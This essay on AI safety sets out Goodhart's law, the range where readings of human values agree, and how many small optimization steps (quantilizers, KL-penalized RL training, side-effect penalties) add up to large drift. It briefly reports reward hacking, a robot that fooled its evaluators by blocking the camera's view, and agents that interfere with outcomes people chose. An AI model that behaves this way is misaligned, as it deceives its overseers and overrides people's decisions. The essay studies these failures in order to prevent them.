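# How small cautious steps by an AI optimizer can add up to a world human values do not cover

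## Where human judgments are settled, and why an optimizer might stay there

An optimizer is a system that selects actions or outcomes because they score highly on some measure. A route planner that looks for the quickest drive is a small example, and an AI system that ran a hospital by its own plans would be a much larger one. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so the measure is nearly always a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want. Much of the research on AI safety concerns what happens when the proxy no longer matches what people want.

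One proposal for preventing harm is to keep a powerful optimizer close to familiar conditions, where human judgments are fairly firm. Most people can tell a good outcome from a bad one there, and different ways of working out what they want lead to the same answer. In very strange conditions, their judgments are no longer firm. The optimizer should therefore improve the world through small changes that people can check, and go further only while people can still judge the results. The worry is that many small changes can add up to a large one, and how serious that is depends on what "familiar", "firm" and "close" mean.

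### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody tries to use it to control things. The newsletter essay *goodhart as epistemologist* contrasts this narrower claim with the maxim people often quote as Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a test of a hundred questions gives a fair picture of what pupils know. If a government rewards schools for the scores alone, teachers will drill those hundred answers, and the scores will soon be a poor measure of education.

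*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. The regressional kind requires only noise. If the proxy *M* equals the goal *G* plus a random error, an optimizer that picks the option with the highest *M* selects partly for *G* and partly for a lucky error, so the option it picks will usually be a little worse than its score suggests. Selecting hard for *M* still finds good options if enormous errors are very rare, but if they are common enough, it mostly finds options with large errors. In the causal kind, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. In the adversarial kind, another party with its own aims games the proxy.

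The extremal kind matters most for strange conditions. A proxy works well in ordinary circumstances, but selecting for very high scores moves the world into circumstances where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough where the observations came from, as a straight line fits a gentle curve over a short stretch but misses it badly further out. Or the relationship itself may change at some threshold *a*, so that *G* = *M* + *x* for scores up to *a* and *G* = *M* + *y* above it. No amount of data from below the threshold reveals *y*. Their example is wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmosphere's boundary layer.

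Height in basketball is another example of this. Taller people tend to play better, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, would have struggled to play at all. A pituitary disorder caused his growth, and he needed leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet, according to *New paper* (2018), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

A simple geometrical model shows how the failure can follow a long period of success. Each random point has a proxy value *U* and a goal value *V*, which have a correlation of 0.9, means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. The model then discards every point outside a circle of radius 5 around the centre as physically impossible. An optimizer draws some of the remaining points and keeps the one with the highest *U*. If it draws only a few, that point's *V* will probably be high too. With more draws, both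 improve, and at *U* = 3 a typical *V* is about 2.7. But the circle limits how high *U* and *V* can be together. At *U* = 4.9, *V* cannot exceed 1, and at the maximum *U* of 5, *V* is exactly 0, its average. Someone watching a weak optimizer would see steady progress on both, but a strong enough optimizer would reach the edge of the circle and lose the gains in *V*.

### Judgments that agree in the middle

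This all assumes that a goal exists behind the proxy, and that one could in principle check the proxy against it. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) applied similar reasoning to the goal itself. He begins with the example that grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness show the same pattern. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries come first when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Australia does very well when the measure is how few people are depressed, and African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives.

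Alexander still treats "happiness" as a meaningful word. People can say without a definition that a millionaire with a loving family and a mansion in the forest is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But they learn the word from clear cases like these. A child hears adults call the millionaire happy and the prisoner sad, and builds a rough rule for using the word. Satisfaction, pleasant feeling and meaning all go together in such cases, so the cases are consistent with several rules. Alexander imagines a Mr Red, whose rule gives most weight to satisfaction with life, and a Ms Green, whose rule gives most weight to pleasant feeling. Mr Red scores Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while Ms Green scores Costa Rica 5 and Finland 4.5. Both immediately say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might agree on 99.9 per cent of such questions and never find out that they have different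 concepts.

On this account, the same is true of moral theories. A utilitarian (who judges by total welfare), a deontologist (who judges by rules) and a religious believer all learned from ordinary cases, and all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. When each theory is taken to its limit, the recommendations have nothing in common. In Alexander's caricatures, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin and the believer has everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander finds his comparison with arm and grip strength too weak here, because the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, whereas the believer would consider a universe of euphoric nerve tissue an abomination rather than a second-best outcome.

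Alexander compares moral judgments to a map of the Bay Area's trains. Several lines share one route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger on that stretch can take any of them. Past West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. In this analogy, people acquired their morals on the shared stretch. Some took morality to mean following the Red Line and others the Green, and nothing happened to expose the difference. The same conflict occurs within individuals. Alexander describes his own intuition as a wish to follow every line at once, which is possible only as far as West Oakland, so he finds either terminus repugnant.

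One commenter took this repugnance as evidence against Alexander, arguing that a person with no real moral system underneath would be indifferent to both extremes. Another, gjm, replied that strong immediate reactions are only the raw material of moral judgment, and that someone can be horrified by a case and still reach no verdict after careful thought. The first commenter still maintained that painlessly exterminating all sentient beings is evil, and that so is a universe tiled with meaningless ones. This objection has some merit, because two theories that disagree about the best possible world can both condemn a particular strange one. Strangeness therefore does not remove every firm judgment. It first removes agreement about which strange worlds are good, which is the agreement an optimizer needs. Alexander also limits his claim to people who, like him, think morality depends on human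 conceptions of it. For someone who believes in moral facts of another kind, the question at the far end of the line is hard but has a right answer.

### Several readings of one person

Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* (2021) closes a sequence of posts on value learning, the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from their words and behaviour. Steiner calls the usual picture "absolute Goodhart": each person has a fixed set of true values, the learned proxy differs slightly from them, and hard optimization turns that small error into a large loss. Every attempt at value learning looks doomed under this picture.

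Steiner denies that there is a set of true human values to aim for. A human being is a physical system, and anyone who wants to say what that system prefers must first choose what counts as part of the person, which of two conflicting statements to believe, and how to extend a preference to circumstances the person has never been in. A reluctant heroin addict wants heroin on one reading and does not on another, and two observers can differ over this without disputing any fact about the addict. Several readings can be acceptable at once. Steiner's replacement for the usual version of Goodhart's law, "relative Goodhart", compares one reading with the other reasonable readings. It claims that pressure to make the world extremely good on one of them often makes it bad on the rest. Researchers can check this claim because they can compare readings with each other, whereas they could never compare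 a proxy with unknown true values. Steiner's view also removes a reason for an optimizer to seek out worlds where the readings diverge, since it holds that the notion of human preferences breaks down there and that no "indescribable heavenworld" is hidden among them.

The difficulty of inferring human values does not show that no true values exist. Goodhart's law also describes the best case, in which there is a true target. If proxies fail even then, the lack of a true target is no reason to worry less. Both points seem right, but they change little about the need for caution, because situations where interpretations of human values diverge are risky whether none of the interpretations is true or nobody can tell which one is.

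The dispute affects how an optimizer should combine the readings. In an example from the same sequence, there are ten models of one person's taste in food. Nine rate a proposed meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The plain average is 101.8, so an optimizer that averages will serve the meal. If one of the ten models is the truth and each is equally likely to be it, averaging is the correct way to bet. If all ten are fair descriptions of the same diner, a meal with nine such low scores is a poor choice, and a rule that gives more weight to the pessimistic scores will reject it. A commenter on Alexander's essay proposed a strict rule of this type, which scales the readings so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases and then picks the option whose worst score is highest. As long as carrying on as before remains an option, the result cannot be much worse than ordinary life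 on any reading in the set, but this guarantee does not cover readings that nobody thought to include.

### The settled range

We can define "familiar conditions", or the settled range, as the situations in which different reasonable readings of human values lead to the same verdicts. This is similar to the range of speeds at which Newton's mechanics is reliable, except that the limit isn't known in advance. We find it by checking where the readings start to disagree, and we trust them less as their disagreement grows.

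A situation can be inside the range and still be bad. The prisoner in chronic pain is well inside it, because his life is going badly on every reading. The range also does not match the world as it is, because Mr Red and Ms Green already disagree about two real countries, Finland and Costa Rica. Staying inside the range protects people's ability to recognise harm but does not prevent the harm itself, so Steiner treats avoiding plainly bad outcomes as a separate task that needs its own methods.

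The definition leaves a good deal vague. The range depends heavily on which readings count as "reasonable", since admitting a single eccentric one can shrink it to almost nothing, and excluding dissenting ones can enlarge it at will. Steiner would let people's own preferences about how others should model them decide which readings count. He concedes that this is circular but thinks the circularity is acceptable. "The same verdicts" needs a tolerance, which the theory does not specify. Comparing readings is also an unsolved problem when they describe the world in different terms, such as momentary sensations in one and the activities that fill a day in another. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the readings come from the same ordinary cases and may share the same mistakes. The range is best thought of as having a gradual boundary.

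### Small changes, with questions in between

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used the example of a system that treats cancer to explore how an optimizer might stay near such a region and still be useful. The system has records of surgeons cutting out tumours, with a score for each operation that reflects how many cancerous cells remained. It can cut with a scalpel as the surgeons did, cut more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. Copying the surgeons is safe, but it limits the system to combining the best features of past operations. The laser and the acid both go beyond the records. Judged only by the number of cancerous cells left, both do better than the scalpel, and the acid does best.

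Armstrong separates laser surgery from acid by looking at what else went along with a good score. Patients whose operations succeeded tended to survive, live for some years and thank the surgeon. Because they lived longer, they also paid more tax and were more prone to dementia. They complained more about pain, since patients with bad news had other complaints. The system should raise the score while keeping this whole pattern roughly as it was. Laser surgery, unlike acid, can do that. The pattern is a rough substitute for a definition of the settled range, and a machine can check it.

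It is a very literal substitute, though. A system that preserved the pattern faithfully would cause some pain on purpose, make sure that the risk of dementia did not fall, and remind patients about their tax returns. So it has to ask. People can tell it which features to ignore or reduce, and can describe operations better than any on record: no cancer, no pain, a short stay, a small bill. Even with those answers Armstrong would not have it maximize any single feature. Less pain is an improvement up to the point where the patient is drugged and blindly cheerful every waking moment, when the other signs of a good life disappear, and the system should stop before it gets there. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, also limits how hard it pushes, but Armstrong sees no obvious way to choose the fraction.)

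He then adds a further margin because he thinks people underestimate their own uncertainty even when they try not to. The system should begin with small changes, ask people for their reactions to those and to imagined later ones, and make larger changes gradually as it learns. He does not take the reactions at face value, because a system that is better than people at finding options will drift towards describing them seductively. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since people choose the seductive descriptions more often. Feedback has failed in simpler settings. In one experiment that Steiner cites, people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball by judging its attempts, and it fooled them by putting its hand between the camera and the ball.

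The case for many corrected steps over one well-planned leap was discussed more fully on the forum LessWrong, where Kaj Sotala (2020), in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, posted an argument by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. It holds that showing someone has run into Goodhart's law requires a standard for judging the results, and that any such standard, examined closely, has Goodhart problems of its own. In the discussion, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explained the word "recursive" by saying that a person who writes down a "true goal" next to a "proxy" has probably written down two proxies of different quality. Nostalgebraist advises crossing the territory between the starting point and the best outcome rather than computing that outcome and trying to "jump to the end", though neither nostalgebraist nor Demski could say formally what crossing it means.

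Another participant, Shmi, offered an analogy from electronics. An amplifier with very high gain and no feedback circuit swings to the limit of its output and stays there. Shmi argued that people are poor at stating what they want and mostly have to rely on a vague sense that something feels right or seems fishy, so they need to proceed cautiously and check often. The analogy fits the settled range well, because people can use that vague sense to judge a situation they are in, but it is little help in judging a distant one described on paper. Demski added that there is no harm in writing down a function that approximates one's preferences, but that it is risky to keep using it after those preferences have changed.

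In the discussion, Brendan Long disputed the premise because he thought that true goals exist and are merely hard to measure. His example was a donor to a COVID-19 charity, who wants fewer actual cases even if a charity could easily fake the official count. Sotala answered that fewer cases is a means to something like preventing deaths or helping society, and that following the chain of goals far enough leads to one with no clear definition. A participant called betulaster recalled a professor's remark that anyone clever enough to cheat on a well-made exam could have passed it honestly. Such an exam is a counterexample to the more pessimistic forms of Goodhart's law, though it depends on an examiner who can foresee roughly what the candidates will try. nostalgebraist conceded that it is hard to prove cleanly that cautious Alice does better than Bob, who computes the global optimum. The proof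 would have to compare how much money each of them won, and that sum would then be the one true target whose existence was in doubt. The argument therefore makes caution sensible but cannot prove that it gives better results.

Steiner would not trust even first-hand evaluations of situations picked for their strangeness, but grants that ruling out such situations would hold back anyone with large ambitions. A commenter on the post noted that sometimes every option lies outside past experience, because the future differs from the past and people want AI systems to invent new technology. If so, an optimizer cannot stay where human judgments are already settled, and the settled range has to grow. Another of Alexander's commenters described moral history as this kind of growth, with generations working carefully at the edge of the established world and extending the moral code a little at a time.

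An optimizer that followed Armstrong's procedure would move outward along that edge, asking people before each enlargement. But each time, people would judge only one small change from the current situation. This leaves open whether caution at each step keeps the whole path within the settled range.

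## How small steps add up

A rule that keeps each step small needs a way to measure steps. The most familiar measure is distance. Designers of AI systems also measure how much more likely each action becomes, or how much a system's whole pattern of behaviour has changed. Small steps add up on all of these measures, but at very different rates.

### Steps as distances

Suppose a list of numbers describes the state of the world, or of an AI system, so that each state is a point in space. If an optimizer takes *n* steps of length *d*, it ends up at most *n* × *d* from where it began, because no route between two points is shorter than the straight line. It gets that far only if all its steps point the same way.

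Steps in random directions mostly cancel out. The squared distance from the start is the sum of the squared step lengths, plus a term for each pair of steps that is positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. For *n* steps of length *d* in random directions, the pair terms cancel on average and leave *n* × *d*², so the typical distance is *d* times the square root of *n*. After 400 steps of length 1, a random walk is about 20 units from its start, while a walk with every step in the same direction is 400 units away.

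Steps that are only slightly aligned go much further than a random walk. If each pair among 400 steps meets at 84 degrees instead of 90 (a cosine of 0.1), the final distance is about 128 step lengths. Any two of these steps would look nearly unrelated, but there are almost 80,000 pairs, and their combined alignment adds more to the final distance than the steps' individual lengths do.

An optimizer's small steps tend to go in the same direction because it chooses each one with the same proxy, much as uphill stays the same direction on a long, even hillside. Errors vary from step to step and largely cancel out, while the movement that raises the proxy accumulates.

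The training of language models provides some direct evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the first model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked parameters during this kind of training in 13 settings, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Single updates were noisy, but over longer stretches most parameters moved in nearly straight lines. The researchers measured straightness with R², the share of a parameter's variation that a steady trend accounts for. In the main run, more than 70 per cent of parameters had an R² above 0.7, and the values clustered near 0.8. A random walk with no preferred direction averages about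 0.44, so this is good evidence of a real trend. When the same model learned from example answers instead of rewards, the values centred on 0.4, no straighter than a random walk.

Wang and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the straight paths, which persisted when they made the updates ten times larger, used an updating method without momentum, or started with a model that had not been fine-tuned. They attribute the straightness to noise. A single reward for a whole answer is a poor guide to which words deserved it, so the effects of rare patterns average out while frequent patterns keep changing the model in the same direction. The trend was steady enough for them to extend it from early in the run, with periodic corrections, and match ordinary training 6.1 times faster. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even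 straighter path, with an R² above 0.96, for the single direction of change that accounts for most of the gains in reasoning.

Steps in a consistent direction take a system further, but their consistency is not a sign that the system is heading somewhere harmful. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary training with training in which the model learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Between an early and a late checkpoint, the main direction of change stayed more constant in the ordinary training.

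### Steps as changes in likelihood

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under a base distribution. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the idea in 2015 for proxies that omit something people care about. Her example was an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, regardless of whether it caused a crash. The base distribution gives each action a probability, such as how often people take it when doing the same job. A quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q*, and picks among those at random in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 1, it imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, though only over actions that people sometimes take.

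The limit follows from the definition. The actions the system keeps had a total probability of *q* before and must have a total of 1 afterwards, so each becomes 1/*q* times as likely, though an action on the borderline rises by less. The actions it drops fall to zero. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. Since harm is never negative and no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/*q*, expected harm rises by at most that factor too. With *q* = 10 per cent, the system's expected harm is at most ten times that of the people it imitates, and this holds without anyone specifying what counts as harm.

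Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this kind of guarantee holds. There must be a limit on how much good the considerations missing from the proxy can do. Otherwise the base distribution might look harmless only because great benefits the proxy omits offset great harms it also omits, and the quantilizer might keep the harms while dropping the benefits. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies, such as one that gave a hopping robot points for leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it in each. One quantilizer, with *q* = 1 per cent, also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the only one the guarantee covered.

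The guarantee compares the system with its base distribution, which can change from one system to the next. Suppose people adopt the system's habits, and designers then build the next system by imitating those people. The output of the first round becomes the base for the second. If each round keeps the top fraction *q* of actions and the ranking stays the same, *k* rounds keep the top *q*ᵏ of the original actions. Three rounds at 10 per cent keep the top 0.1 per cent, and the limit on expected harm rises to 1,000 times the expected harm under the original base distribution.

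For example, people might use a harmful trick once in 10,000 attempts, while the proxy ranks it above everything else. If each round can make the trick at most ten times likelier than it was in the round before, the first round can raise its frequency to 1 in 1,000, the second to 1 in 100, and the third to 1 in 10. After the fourth round, the system uses the trick every time, even though no round exceeds the limit.

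The limits multiply even if the ranking changes between rounds, so three rounds still leave only a thousandth of the original distribution. But one faulty proxy no longer determines which thousandth remains. A harmful action has to rank well on several proxies to survive, which makes the worst case much less likely.

Repetition can also break the guarantee altogether. Carey notes that a real quantilizer learns from a sample of human behaviour and only approximates the true distribution, so it may give a little probability to actions that people never took. The human probability of these actions is zero, and multiplying it by 1/*q* still gives zero, so no value of 1/*q* allows for them. Carey proves that a strategy that includes even one such action can perform arbitrarily badly. Each new round of imitation could introduce another.

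The same multiplication occurs within a single plan. A system that makes two choices, each from the top eighth, can make a particular pair 64 times likelier, whereas one that ranked whole pairs and kept the top eighth could make it only 8 times likelier. This does no damage if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice. Often it isn't. For example, a libel can consist entirely of common words, with the harm coming from their combination.

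### Steps as changes in the whole pattern

Developers of language models usually measure change with KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each possible output's new probability to its old one. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

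During training, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the procedure maximizes

average reward − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀).

Here *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the reference model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible *π* has a simple form:

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*.

The formula multiplies each output *y*'s reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward *r*(*y*), and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the formula for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the quantity above gives *β* ln *Z* − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*). Only the last term depends on *π*, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the quantity is largest when *π* equals *π*\*.

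If the reference stays fixed, this also limits the total drift. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, give a short proof. The reference model pays no penalty, so the optimum must score at least as well as the reference does. The gain in average reward is therefore at least *β* times the divergence, or

KL(*π*\* ‖ *π*₀) ≤ reward gain / *β*.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum is at most 1/*β* nats from the reference, however many small updates it takes to reach it. Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that a real model can overshoot the optimum if training goes on too long. In their reading comprehension experiments, accuracy at the higher learning rate ended about six points below its best. Halving the learning rate reduced the drop to just over one point.

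Updating the reference model each round removes the limit on total change. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes both options. With a fixed reference, training searches within a ball around the initial model. If each round instead uses the previous round's model as its reference, the penalty for moving away from the reference still restrains every round, but the changes can add up and carry the model away from where it started.

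Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive how far a model can move from the original over repeated rounds of training, when each round penalizes divergence only from the previous round's result. With proxy reward *r* and penalty strength *β*, the first round multiplies each output's probability by exp(*r*/*β*), apart from a normalizing constant. The second round multiplies the result by the same factor, for a total of exp(2*r*/*β*). After *k* rounds the factor is exp(*kr*/*β*), the same as a single round with a penalty of *β*/*k*. Ten rounds at full penalty strength therefore have the same optimum as one round at a tenth of that strength, and the limit on divergence from the original model grows to *k* times the reward gain divided by *β*. The derivation assumes that each round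 reaches its optimum and that the proxy stays the same. It covers only the final optimum on that proxy, and in actual training the two routes led to models of different quality.

### A behaviour that starts at 1 per cent

Suppose a model shows some behaviour 1 per cent of the time, the behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and *β* = 1. Each round multiplies the odds of the behaviour by *e*, about 2.72. The odds begin at 1 to 99, so after *k* rounds they are *e*ᵏ to 99.

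| Round | Probability of the behaviour | Divergence from the previous round (nats) | Sum of the steps so far (nats) | Divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.123 | 0.314 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.050 | 0.459 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 0.492 | 4.56 |

The optimum would stay at 2.7 per cent if the reference were fixed, but with a moving reference the model ends up showing the behaviour almost all the time. No step exceeds about 0.12 nats and all ten add up to about 0.49, yet the model ends 4.56 nats from where it began. The maximum in this example is 4.61 nats, which the model would reach if it always showed the behaviour. The last steps are tiny because there is almost nothing left to change.

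The sum of the steps would look just as reassuring for a much rarer behaviour. If the behaviour began at one in a million, it would pass 99 per cent in the nineteenth round. It would then be 13.7 nats from the start, but the steps would add up to only about half a nat. The sum stays small because the fixed-reference bound applies to each round separately. No step can exceed that round's gain in reward divided by *β*, and the gains from all the rounds cannot total more than 1.

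A sum of KL divergences can be very misleading because KL divergence behaves more like the square of a distance than like a distance. For two bell curves of the same width, it is half the square of the gap between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Ten equal shifts in one direction produce a gap ten times as wide as a single shift does, and a divergence a hundred times as large, which is ten times the sum of the divergences of the individual steps. The sum equals the total divergence only when the shifts are at right angles to each other, as they roughly are in a random walk through many dimensions. When an optimizer's steps all point in the same direction, the sum is too small.

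Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the exact worst case for bell curves of any width and in any number of dimensions. If two small steps have divergences *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, the total can reach about *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + 2√(*ε*₁*ε*₂), which is the square of √*ε*₁ + √*ε*₂. Two equal steps can therefore produce four times the divergence of one, whereas the best earlier bound allowed eight times. The rule also comes fairly close in the 1 per cent example, which does not involve bell curves. The square roots of the ten steps' divergences add up to 1.99, and the square of that is 3.95, against a true total of 4.56.

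With some measures, the total change over many steps is at most the sum of the changes at each step. Total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, has this property because it obeys the triangle inequality. By Pinsker's inequality, it is also at most the square root of half the KL divergence. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) combines these two facts to bound how far a system can drift when each update has a KL limit. The bound never understates the drift, but it is loose. A limit of 0.123 nats per step allows a shift in probability of about 0.25 each time. By the fifth step the bound exceeds 1, the maximum total variation distance, so it no longer rules anything out.

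### When drift stays bounded

Repeated rounds do not always move a system far from its starting point. If the reward changes from round to round, the optimum after *k* rounds is the original distribution times exp((*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ)/*β*), again apart from a constant. Drift therefore depends on whether some outputs keep receiving more reward than others, and several things can prevent that.

A proxy that levels off can limit how far the model drifts, but only if many of its original outputs already earn the top score. Suppose half of them do. Repeated rounds will gradually eliminate the other half, but they cannot favour one top-scoring output over another, so the divergence from the start never exceeds 0.69 nats. The behaviour in the table also earned the top score, but it made up only 1 per cent of the original outputs, so the model had to diverge by 4.56 nats to reach it.

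Steps may also cancel each other, but random cancellation only slows the drift. A random walk that is typically 20 units from its start after 400 steps will typically be about 40 units away after 1,600. Keeping the system within a fixed distance requires a pull back towards the start. If each step first moves the system back by 5 per cent of its distance from the start and then 1 unit outward, it never gets more than 20 units away, even if every outward move is in the same direction. A penalty with a fixed reference supplies this pull, but a moving reference removes it, because after every reset the pull is towards wherever the system has just arrived.

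Feedback can also change the target. Ackermann and colleagues mention that developers can retrain the proxy during the process on new data from the current model, although this is costly. Suppose people notice the behaviour in the table when it reaches 60 per cent, and from then on it earns −1 instead of 1. Five more rounds bring it back to 1 per cent. This works only if people object to where the system has ended up, even if they had no objection to the last step.

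### From distance to judgment

None of these quantities measures how far a system is from the settled range, where readings of human values agree. The behaviour in the table could be a greeting or a fraud, and the divergence would be 4.56 nats either way. A low divergence doesn't prove safety either. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, stress that KL controls only an average and does not directly prevent rare, very large changes in probability. Their concern was unstable training, but the point also applies to harm. A behaviour whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats to the divergence. A quantilizer at 10 per cent could not make that change in a single round.

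Connecting distance to judgment requires a limit on how quickly disagreement between the readings can grow. We can score each output from 0 to 1 by how much the readings disagree about it. The average of any such score can change by no more than the total variation distance, so by Pinsker's inequality the average disagreement rises by at most √(KL/2). Yamamoto and Kawahara use the same kind of argument to limit how much a model's stored knowledge can change. At a divergence of 0.12 nats, average disagreement can rise by about 0.25. From 2 nats upwards, the limit is useless because it is at least 1, the full range of the score.

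This argument treats disagreement about an output as fixed, but disagreement also depends on the world in which the output appears. A system that approves one new building a day by the same rule has zero divergence from its original behaviour, but it may still cover a valley with buildings. To know whether the system remains in the settled range, we need to measure changes in the world itself and know how fast disagreement grows along the path the system is taking.

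Suppose that disagreement grows by at most 0.01 for each unit of distance in the world, and that people can tolerate a rise of 0.3. Then 30 units are safe. With one-unit steps, a random walk would usually still be within that distance after 400 steps, while an optimizer whose steps all point the same way could leave it after 30. Nobody has a figure like 0.01 for human values, though people could estimate one by comparing the readings at successive points along the path. Even a good estimate would fail at a sudden threshold like the one in Manheim and Garrabrant's wind example.

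## Measuring an agent's effects from the start, from inaction or from the last step

Research on side effects offers ways to measure how much an AI system has changed the world itself. It deals with agents, which are systems that act step by step in an environment and earn reward for completing a task. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. In the standard example, an agent has to cross a room, and a vase stands in the direct path. If the agent earns reward only for reaching the far side, it has no reason to go round the vase.

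A designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to list everything else the agent should leave alone. A side-effect penalty replaces the list with a charge for change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of

task reward − *β* × *d*(current state; reference state).

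Here *d* measures the difference between two states of the world, and *β* sets how heavily that difference is penalized, much as it does in a KL penalty. With a suitable *β*, the agent will walk round the vase, which takes little time, but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The designer chooses *d* and the reference state separately, and whether a slow build-up of changes ever affects the penalty depends mainly on the reference state.

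### Four reference points

Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent can always choose to do nothing, which has the same effect as switching it off for one step. At step *t*, there are then four natural states to compare the world with:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The never-acted state is the world as it would be at step *t* if the agent had done nothing at every step since the beginning.
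- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be at step *t* if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but had done nothing at the latest step.
- The previous state is the world as it was at step *t* − 1.

Suppose the only thing that matters is the water level in a reservoir. At each step, the agent raises it by 1 unit and rain raises it by 0.5. After 20 steps, the water is 30 units above its starting level. Rain alone would have raised it by 10, so the agent's own contribution is 20. The stepwise baseline starts from step 19, when the water had risen 28.5 units. If the agent had then done nothing, rain would have brought the total to 29. The actual total is 30, so the measured change is 1.

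| Reference | Change at step *t* | Change at step 20 | First step above a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1.5*t* | 30 | 4 |
| Never-acted state | *t* | 20 | 6 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | 1 | 1 | never |
| Previous state | 1.5 | 1.5 | never |

For measuring drift, the first two references are fixed. The world in which the agent never acted changes as the rain falls, but the agent's actions cannot alter it. The other two references move, and after a million steps they would still give 1 and 1.5.

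A penalty is less strict than a cap, because an agent may accept the penalty if each step brings enough reward. If the reference is fixed, though, the penalty can grow with total distance. Suppose each step gives the agent a reward of 1 and the penalty is a tenth of the square of the measured change. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0.1 at every step, so the agent keeps raising the water forever. Under the never-acted reference, each unit adds more to the penalty than the one before. The sixth adds 1.1, which is more than its reward, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would stop at five. The penalty also recurs for as long as the extra water remains, which gives an agent that plans further ahead a reason to stop sooner.

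### Why designers moved the reference

Fixed references create bad incentives of their own. If the reference is the starting state, an agent that did nothing would still break the cap at step 11 because of the rain, so it would have a reason to stop the rain. Researchers call this interference. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touched the dish. But eating the sushi is irreversible, and when the researchers measured change from the starting state, two of the three penalties they tried made the agent take the dish away. Over a longer period, the same incentive would give an agent a reason to prevent changes that people had chosen to make.

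The never-acted reference removes this incentive, since the person eats the sushi in that world too. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) define a penalty as creating an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some other behaviour would score better than the default of doing nothing. They proved that their version of the never-acted reference creates no such incentive in a deterministic world. In a world with chance events, those events need to turn out the same way in the real and imagined histories. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone on that occasion and avoid breaking the vase itself on the other nine. Averaging over all ten cases gives the wrong comparison for each of them, and it is unclear how to match chance events outside a simulation.

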